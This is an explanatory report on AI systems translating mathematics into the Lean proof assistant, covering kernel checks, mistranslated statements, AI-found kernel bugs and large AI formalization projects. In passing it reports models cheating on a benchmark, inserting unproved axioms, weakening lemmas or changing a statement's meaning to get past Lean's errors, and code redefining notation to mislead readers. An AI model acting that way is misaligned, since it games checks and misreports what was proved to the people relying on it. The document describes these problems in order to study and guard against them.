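# Can language models reliably translate mathematics into Lean?

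## What does Lean check when an AI translates mathematics into it?

In autoformalization, an AI system translates mathematics from ordinary prose into a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, the most popular such language among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in it as code, and the computer accepts a proof or reports where it fails. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Until recently, people did nearly all formalizing by hand, in Lean and older proof assistants, and it was slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. He says autoformalization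 became a practical tool in 2026.

The author of a Lean proof, human or AI, rarely spells out every inference, and instead writes short commands, called tactics, to do things like simplify an expression or settle a piece of arithmetic. A large program called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof object, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 1 can have the type of natural numbers, and a statement is itself a type whose members are its proofs. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that the proof object has the right type, which is long, mechanical work. De Moura describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), meaning that the kernel has to reject on its own any nonsense the elaborator produces. For the same reason, nobody needs to trust the language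 model that wrote a proof, as long as the kernel is sound.

Most projects build on existing work, and any new proof can draw on Mathlib, a library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began in 2017. It now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of Lean, from more than 700 contributors. Human experts review what goes in. Their review matters more for the definitions than for the proofs, because the kernel can check a proof about continuous functions, but only a person can confirm that the library's definition of "continuous" is the usual one.

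Here is a small theorem in Lean, adapted from Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*:

```
theorem am_gm (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement is everything before the `:=`. It introduces two real numbers, assumes that neither is negative, and concludes that their geometric mean is at most their ordinary average. The proof belongs after the `:=`, but here there is only `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, which lets people lay out a long argument first and fill the gaps later.

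An axiom is a statement declared true without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. An author can add others, and Lean's kernel will accept any valid proof that uses them. A proof that depends on an added axiom establishes its theorem only if that axiom is true. If the added axiom is contradictory, Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

### Three tasks under one name

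The word autoformalization covers three jobs, and the worth of the kernel's approval depends on which of them an AI system has done.

In statement translation, the system writes a theorem's statement in Lean without proving it. The kernel can confirm that the result is well formed, which rules out statements such as "a triangle is less than 7". It cannot confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the original prose, because the prose is not part of its input.

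Proof formalization starts from a statement already fixed in Lean, usually with an informal proof as a guide, and succeeds when Lean accepts a proof that contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The kernel is most useful here because its approval establishes that the theorem, as stated in Lean, is true, though not that the informal proof was sound. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a wrong argument that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because that product is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When a user asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

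In their other exercise, the informal proof was correct. It showed that for a real symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least zero. It first changed to a basis in which A is diagonal, but the Lean proof skipped that step and used the symmetry of A directly. Two chats with one model cannot show how often Lean proofs depart from the informal ones, but one clear case shows that a valid Lean proof can accompany a broken informal one. If the Lean proof silently fixes an error, that doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a referee cannot tell from the Lean code whether the paper's own argument works.

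Whole-text translation, which would serve the referee, means translating every definition, lemma and argument of a paper or book into Lean while preserving its meaning. The kernel can still confirm that each Lean proof establishes its Lean statement, but it can't check whether each Lean lemma means the same as the one in the paper, or whether the two proofs follow the same argument. Bastounis and colleagues treat whole-text translation as a separate and much harder problem. They are right to separate it, because someone who says an AI system has "formalized the paper" could mean either this or the easier problem.

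### Two statements that go wrong

Small errors can creep into the translation of a statement, even though this looks like the easiest of these jobs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's example of a flawed Lean translation amounts to the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. The translation lacks the hypothesis that a, b and c are positive.

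Lean accepts the nearly correct translation because it is well-formed, even though it is false. Lean would not accept a proof of it, so an AI system trying to prove it would fail or would prove its negation, and someone would then look for the reason.

An error that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, had opened a thread on the Lean community's chat server about Gauss, a formalizing agent built by the company Math Inc. Jason Rute asked there what would happen if the agent needed the fact that one half is less than one and wrote this:

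```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

By default, Lean treats 1 and 2 here as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers discards the remainder. So 1/2 is 0, and the theorem states that 0 is less than 1. The proof is valid and the theorem's name describes what the author wanted, but the theorem is useless to anyone who later needs the fact about the fraction one half. Writing `(1/2 : ℝ)`, which marks the number as real, would have prevented this.

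Rute offered this as a toy example. Poiroux replied that it had happened a few times in the Gauss project. In later steps, the agent sometimes skipped the misformalized lemmas and sometimes used them, and people had to step in when a misformalized statement turned out to be unprovable. An error in a lemma may show up when a later step needs the lemma and fails, but the main theorem comes last, so no later step can reveal an error in it.

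### Four questions for AI-written Lean code

Buzzard wrote his post in November 2026, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. He lists four questions to ask before accepting a theorem as correct because Lean has checked it, especially when an AI system wrote the code.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Anyone who reads Lean can quickly check a two-line statement about Fermat, but a statement from modern research may rest on definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked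 the definitions there of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is some evidence, because a mistake in defining one of those groups could easily make the classification false, and so impossible to prove. A proof protects against errors like the one in the Fermat example, but much less against a statement that has become true for the wrong reason.

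The next check is whether the code compiles, which can be difficult to establish for a large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the work until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building a Lean project can execute arbitrary commands. Code that compiles under one release of Lean may also fail under a later one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an account of the 26 small Lean files behind one AI-written website, records that two no longer compiled under the current release. After repairs, six different kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen sentences on the site had overstated what the files prove.

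The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. The best guide to checking this is *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's own manual, the Lean Language Reference. Two blue check marks beside a theorem show that the kernel has accepted its proof, but they appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier lemma that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry`, because Lean treats it as an axiom and the command lists every axiom the theorem depends on. A clean result contains at most the three standard axioms. Running this command is a sensible precaution with language models. In the Gauss thread, Matthew Ballard recalled a podcast guest describing the tendency of GPT-5, then a new model, to insert axioms into Lean code.

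Code can use only accepted axioms and still mislead a reader, for instance by redefining notation so that a theorem on the screen reads like one statement while the kernel checks another. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-written proofs with possibly malicious code, and for such code they recommend a tool named comparator. A person first writes a short trusted file containing the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system submits its own file with the proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, then checks that the two statements and all the definitions they use match, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that every kernel it has been set to run accepts the proof. If the trusted file misstates the theorem, comparator will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

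### The kernel bugs of 2026

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

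According to de Moura, the official kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of type definition, so a malformed expression could get through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. The developers fixed the bug an hour later and issued new releases. The bug was in the program and did not affect the logic it implements. Nanoda did make the missing check, but the older copy had an unrelated bug, fixed a week before, and the false proof exploited both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Comparator would not have helped either. The false disproof is the only result de Moura connects with the kernel bug. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger that bug, because the elaborator catches the malformed expression before it reaches the kernel.

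Patrick Hulin had already found another fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used AI models to search the kernel for faults and found several more, including three ways to prove a contradiction, which the developers fixed in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) notes that all three needed specially constructed input. They are therefore a concern for someone checking a stranger's proof, but hardly for a team compiling its own.

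In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, a rival proof assistant with a different design, was scornful of using a second kernel. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car that fails to start when the first one breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found by then. That answers much of Paulson's complaint, though these were planned attacks, not errors in published mathematics, and one of the September faults also got past nanoda. Independent kernels fail together less often than one kernel fails alone, but nobody has measured how much less often.

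Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, which have shipped with Lean since October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A single command rechecks a project with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The guarantee depends on ordinary set theory being consistent, on the official kernel having checked the proof correctly, and on the compiler having no bug that affects the result. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

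Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so a second check of an ordinary-sized project now takes almost no time. AI-written projects are much larger. The largest that de Moura mentions exceeds 50 million lines, twenty times the length of Mathlib, and people have begun to propose libraries of more than a billion lines. He writes that the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

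## What have AI systems formalized, and how much did people help?

A large formalization used to take a team of experts years. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began in December 2020 when Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a proof he wanted to be sure of. A large group led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022. AI systems now do work on that scale in days, with less human help. In September 2025 people supplied a detailed plan of the whole proof, and a year later, in one project, they wrote a single line of Lean.

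### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem says that there are about x/log x primes up to x. Number theorists often state it with a function ψ(x), which adds up log p over all the powers of primes p that are no larger than x. In that form the theorem says that ψ(x)/x tends to 1. The strong version also limits the error:

ψ(x) = x + O(x · exp(−c√(log x))) for some constant c > 0.

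The error is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets, which eventually becomes smaller than x divided by any chosen power of log x. In January 2024 Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set the challenge of proving this in Lean, and volunteers began working on it in an open project. In September 2025 Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had finished the proof in about three weeks. The company says the result is about 25,000 lines long, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions.

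According to Poiroux's post on the Lean forum, Gauss wrote all of the four files on complex analysis and the behaviour of the Riemann zeta function. For three more files, people took existing work from the Kontorovich–Tao project and changed a few statements, and Gauss repaired the proofs. People also wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked mainly upwards from the simplest lemmas. When it failed to prove one, it reported whether it had mistranslated the statement, the step was too big, or the informal statement was wrong. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, often by adding intermediate steps. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up with a network of smaller lemmas beneath it. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand for translation errors.

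The experts on the forum were impressed, with reservations. Adam Topaz thought it "pretty generous" to call the blueprint high-level, because most of its lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would omit. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the keywords `structure` and `class`, which people use in Lean to package new concepts, and found neither. Jason Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic and some trivial. He wasn't surprised that Math, Inc. had picked a theorem that needs so few, and expected a definition-heavy proof like that of Fermat's Last Theorem to be "a very different beast". Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalize Fermat, said he would be elated if Math, Inc. finished first, but he too was unsure how such systems would handle definitions. Kim Morrison, who had already found an error in one file, wanted to know if Gauss could repair its code when Lean and Mathlib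 changed.

Kontorovich called the work a great achievement with "many caveats", which he promised to set out in a few days, but he did not return to the thread to do so. Rute supplied one caveat. Math, Inc. had contrasted its three weeks with the roughly 18 months that the human project had taken, but many of the volunteers were there to learn Lean, and experts had probably formalized the ordinary prime number theorem much faster. The comparison also leaves out that Gauss started from some of the volunteers' code. Gauss quickly filled in a proof that mathematicians had already broken into very small pieces.

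### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions is to centre them on the points of a lattice called E8, where they fill π⁴/384 of the space, about a quarter. Her proof, which earned her a Fields Medal, uses a theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. The theorem turns any function that satisfies certain conditions into an upper limit on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed such a function, which mathematicians call a magic function, whose limit is exactly the density of the E8 packing.

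She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing the proof in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that before Gauss took over, people had written a blueprint, the definitions and the statement of the main theorem, and had constructed the magic function in Lean. They still had to prove, among other things, that the function's two components are their own Fourier transforms, up to sign. In February 2026, Gauss completed the rest in five days. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had expected to need another six months.

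Gauss then spent two weeks on the 24-dimensional case, which Viazovska and four others had solved soon after the first. This time nobody wrote a blueprint. Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the original paper, and the agent looked up other literature as needed. Gauss had less human help than before, but the paper uses techniques similar to those of the eight-dimensional proof, and Gauss already had a large body of Lean code on sphere packings and modular forms to draw on. The result does not show that Gauss could have formalized a paper in a field without such code.

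The published line counts cover different dimensions and different stages of the work. For dimension 8, Hariharan and colleagues give about 20,000 lines before Gauss, 80,000 after it, and 60,000 after a round of compression. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* gives about 120,000 lines for dimension 24. Math, Inc. reports about 200,000 lines for both dimensions together, after Gauss had shortened its own code from a peak of 500,000.

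The original team had mixed feelings. Hariharan told Scientific American that Math, Inc. had shown his team some early results in the fall of 2025 and then stopped communicating, leaving them unsure whether it was still working on the problem. "It was our project," he said, and part of it was supposed to become a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux replied for Math, Inc. that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it chose to improve Gauss. It then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when it succeeded. He conceded that the company, in its excitement, had not fully considered the consequences, and that from outside this could look like deliberate secrecy.

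There was also a disagreement about what the project was for. The team wanted to understand the proof of Viazovska's theorem better, though nobody had doubted the result, and to build a library that others could use. The code Gauss wrote served neither purpose well. Hariharan and colleagues, who include Poiroux, describe proofs hundreds of lines long, lemmas for facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and patterns repeated where a person would have written one reusable lemma. Tidying the proof has been harder than generating it. The team has been bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards, and may still replace parts of it with new proofs. It is also still working out how closely the code follows the proof in the blueprint. Math, Inc. has promised to help keep the code usable, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*,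 ask for the same in formalization generally.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens of output. In the 2025 forum thread, Rute had doubted that Math, Inc.'s approach would extend to this theorem, joking that, for one thing, the company's mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman would have to learn the proof. Nobody had to learn it for Anthropic's formalization.

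The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic and Columbia University, built with colleagues. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind it, describes the central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Any agent can take on any statement, and the tree shows which other statements it depends on, so an agent that has forgotten earlier work can use the tree to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compiling. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse what others have proved.

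Agents wrote the statements as well as the proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument about power series, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its planned route. The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem of Barry Mazur that the proof needs, but they finished it that evening.

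People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean. Their only mathematical guidance was an occasional instruction about priorities, such as to get Mazur's theorem done soon. But the agents had a lot of earlier human work to draw on. They adapted 106 files from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's, and followed his project's blueprint for the opening reduction. For the main argument they had a detailed published exposition of Wiles's proof, written by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor in 1995. Buzzard's own team was formalizing a more modern proof, as he explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), so the agents did not just finish his team's work.

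The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, and the agents proved about 800 more that it does not need. The proof is 13 million lines long, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which largely settles whether the agents proved the right thing. An error in a definition used only in intermediate steps could not make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement does not mention that definition. But the error could mislead anyone who wanted to reuse an intermediate theorem.

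Buzzard reported for the Xena Project that the code compiled on the machine he borrowed. He told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because this one has many layers, each resting on those below. That partly answers the worry about definitions from a year before. However, the agents that built on the earlier layers were part of the same project, and Anthropic says that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also said that we learn a great deal from the result about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

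Few mathematicians could pay for six billion tokens. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, using three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me.

### A mathematician's own workflow

By October 2026 a mathematician could do this without a company's help. Scott Armstrong, who works on partial differential equations at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, wrote that colleagues kept taking him for a humblebragger when he told them how easy it was. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, therefore published his instructions, along with a list of what he and his collaborators had formalized in the previous two to three weeks:

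| What they formalized | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the existence of weak solutions | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems for the same equations | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A new paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on Navier–Stokes | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
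| Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher's paper on homogenization | not stated | 381,000 |

Two more of his papers were finished but not yet public, and one of them took more than a million lines.

His method starts with a folder of sources, preferably several accounts of the same theorem. He opens a session with one strong model, at that time Claude Opus 5.5, and tells it to act as the orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns it to other agents. If there is no single paper to follow, the orchestrator has a GPT-6 Astra agent work out which of the available proofs would be easiest to formalize. A second agent audits the answer, and a third writes the blueprint, a job that people did for Gauss in 2025.

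The orchestrator next builds a dependency graph, a map of the proof in which nodes are statements and arrows are implications. It has the most important statements, including the key lemmas, written in Lean and then frozen so that no agent can change them. Otherwise, an agent that could not prove a lemma might change it into an easier one. Freezing doesn't correct a statement that was already wrong, so somebody has to read the statements before they are frozen.

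Up to 12 agents then write proofs in parallel. Most of them run on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that Armstrong estimates gets about 80% of the work right. Stronger models fix the rest and take over the hardest parts, and Claude Sonnet agents do the audits. Armstrong runs everything on a server, so the agents keep working when he closes his laptop. He recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and has several of each.

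The hours he gives cover the agents' run but not his own preparation. He had been practising since at least the spring, when he and Julia Kempe formalized a classical theory of partial differential equations. He is also an expert in the field, well placed to notice a wrong statement. But Liehr and colleagues gave a similar account in November 2026, saying that the special workflows they had needed in February and March had become largely unnecessary. They give a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on itself and Mathlib.

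Line counts are a poor guide to how much mathematics such a project contains. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people years, yet it is not much longer than Armstrong's first project in the table. The agents produced that much code in less time partly because they work fast and partly because their code is wordy.

### How models score when experts write the statements

All these projects are successes that someone chose to publish, whereas a benchmark also counts failures. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT lecture notes. Most of the team worked at Meta, where some of them had earlier set agents to work formalizing 26 textbooks. They chose theorems a little beyond what Mathlib covers. Mathematicians with at least PhD-level training wrote each statement in Lean, along with every definition it needed,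 and a second expert reviewed the result.

The AI system receives this fixed statement and the source's informal proof. It can search Mathlib and run Lean until it has spent $200 on the task, but it has no internet access. It may add any definitions and lemmas. Because many models try to cheat, the graders move only the system's proof files into a fresh copy of the task, where comparator and nanoda check them.

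| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Cost relative to the cheapest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 (82%) | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 (62%) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 (59%) | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 (53%) | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 (53%) | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 (52%) | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 (48%) | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 (45%) | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 (44%) | 9.7 |

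The last column gives the median ratio of each model's cost to the lowest cost on the same task, counting only the 129 tasks that all nine models solved. All nine models failed on 59 tasks, and only Astra solved another 66. Luck seems to matter little, since when Arnal and colleagues ran two of the models three times each on 72 tasks, each model had the same outcome all three times on 69 of them.

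The ability to run Lean matters a great deal. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% under normal conditions, but under 3% with one attempt and no tools. Having the informal proof hardly mattered. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the source text and 200 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. It did need the text for a few theorems, such as the Nagell–Lutz theorem on elliptic curves, where it used the source's sequence of lemmas. In most cases, though, a model that has the Lean statement can find a proof without being shown one, so success on this benchmark is not evidence that a model has translated the author's argument.

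Arnal and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is missing background theory. In Astra's 281 solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs use is in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than in the proofs of the target statements. Nearly three quarters of the solutions introduce new definitions, in contrast to the 30 basic ones in the Gauss project. The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer other models tended to solve it, with a correlation of −0.84. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that particular models are better at particular fields.

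The explanation is plausible and fits Poiroux's remark to Scientific American that many areas still lack the building blocks in Lean, but the evidence for it is indirect. A long, difficult proof also needs more supporting lemmas, even where the library is good, and the code measurements come only from tasks that Astra solved. A more direct test would be to add the missing theory to the library and rerun the failed tasks.

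The scores also don't measure how well the models translate statements, since experts wrote all of those. The experts sometimes had to depart from the source. One of the books, on submodular functions, left a factor of one half out of a formula, and the experts restored it in the Lean statement.

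## How often does the Lean version say something other than what was meant?

In AutoformBench, experts wrote the Lean statements and the models only had to prove them. Elsewhere the AI system usually writes the statements too, and someone has to check whether they are faithful to the original mathematics. The easiest measure is the compile rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed, but it doesn't measure whether they mean what was intended.

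An automatic equivalence test needs a Lean statement that an expert has already written, and compares the translation with it. One such test, BEq+, searches for a proof that each statement implies the other, but it can miss a real match. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini two wordings of a theorem about an equation with infinitely many solutions. From one wording, the model wrote that the set of solutions is infinite, and from the other, that distinct natural numbers map to distinct solutions. The two statements are equivalent, but BEq+ failed to prove it. A stronger search would produce false matches, because any two provable theorems imply each other, whatever they are about.

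A language model can also grade how well the Lean code matches the prose. This method doesn't need a Lean version written by an expert and works on thousands of statements, but the grades are inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave two textually identical Lean statements grades of 10 and 2 out of 10.

All the other measures are judged against human reading, but human readers also disagree. One exercise in the same study says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses (a matrix group) contains the identity matrix. Three reviewers gave its translation scores of 10, 5 and 2. The two who scored it lower had noticed that Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean statement but does not contain the identity.

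### A third of what compiled

Zhang and colleagues took 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Eight systems had to write each statement in Lean, without a proof. A translation passed if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both graded it at least 9 out of 10. Seven of the systems had one attempt and no tools. The eighth, an agent running on GPT-5.2, could search Mathlib, get a draft from a specialized model, and run Lean and repair its code.

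| System | Compiled | Passed | Compiled but failed | Real errors among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 73 | 27 | 46 | 44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 62 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| Herald Translator | 49 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| Goedel-Prover | 47 | 14 | 33 | 32 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 44 | 30 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimina-Prover | 24 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

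The two Kimina models and StepFun attempted only 217 of the statements. For the last column, people reviewed the agent's failures, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rest.

The agent's translations compiled for 87% of the statements but passed for only 58%, so a third of those that compiled did not pass. These figures come from the October 2026 revision. The proportion was nearly the same in the first version, from the summer, which used 400 statements; 116 of the 358 translations that compiled did not pass.

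The agent made one of its errors in translating a theorem that a complex analytic function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it takes every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent's version let the loops shrink anywhere in the complex plane, where every loop can shrink to a point. The second condition is therefore always true, and the Lean statement amounts to the false claim that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm.

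Three people read all 67 of the agent's translations that the judges had rejected. By majority, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. A fourth person read 70 translations that had passed and agreed with the judges on 67. From these audits, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful. They estimate 11% for Aristotle, a stronger system from the company Harmonic, based on 59 translations. These estimates depend on how strict the readers were. One reader found 22 of the 67 rejected translations faithful, while another found only 8 of 62 faithful. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had approved at least three translations that were wrong.

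Running Lean accounted for most of the agent's extra successes and most of its extra errors. With no tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which 45 passed. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it compiled 203, of which 127 passed. This added 82 good translations and 67 that compiled but failed. An agent can get rid of an error message by correcting the statement or by changing what it means, and Lean's output is the same in both cases. With Lean's messages, 83% of the translations the agent finished within two steps passed, compared with 12% of those that took 19 steps or more, though harder statements also take longer.

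All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. In October, Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each statement, without tools. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, each passed on 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. The judge rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but the two reviewing models found only four real errors in those, one by Astra and three by Opus. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, and some came from flaws in the textbooks. One book says that two continuous functions that agree on a dense set are equal if the space they map from is Hausdorff (any two points have separate neighbourhoods), but the condition should apply to the space they map to. Both models translated this error literally, and GPT-5.2 gave Astra's version 4 and Opus's essentially identical one 10.

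Four errors are about 1% of what the two newer models compiled. The true share must be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the same review missed about one in six human-confirmed errors in a trial on older outputs. One reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, was assessing its own work among others. The models may also have seen these public textbooks in training. Still, the same method found most of the older agent's errors, so the improvement looks real, at least for textbook mathematics, since the study includes no statements from research.

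### Checking takes longer than translating

If a judge's rejections of the best models are mostly mistakes, careful users need people to check the translations, which is slow. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set out to translate all 1,966 exercises in *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook by David Dummit and Richard Foote. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5, produced at least one compiling statement for 1,877 of them. Two team members must approve each exercise, one who prepares it and one who reviews it, and the team has finished 430. They describe this checking as the most time-consuming and subtle part of the work. Claude Opus 4.7, as judge, rated 51% of Codex's files faithful and another 38% partly faithful, but the team had not calibrated it against experts and uses its grades only to compare models.

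The people in the project made mistakes too. The inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order, and someone had written the Lean version without reversing the order. Claude noticed. Another exercise has a gap in the book itself. For an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, it asks the reader to show that

(1 + p)^(p^(n−2)) is not congruent to 1 modulo pⁿ.

When n = 1, the inner exponent is −1 and the expression makes no sense in whole numbers, so a human reader assumes that n is at least 2. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 2 is 0, and the statement becomes the false claim that 1 + p is not congruent to 1 modulo p. Aristotle found the counterexample p = 3, n = 1, and the team added the missing hypothesis.

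### Changing the words, and changing the proof

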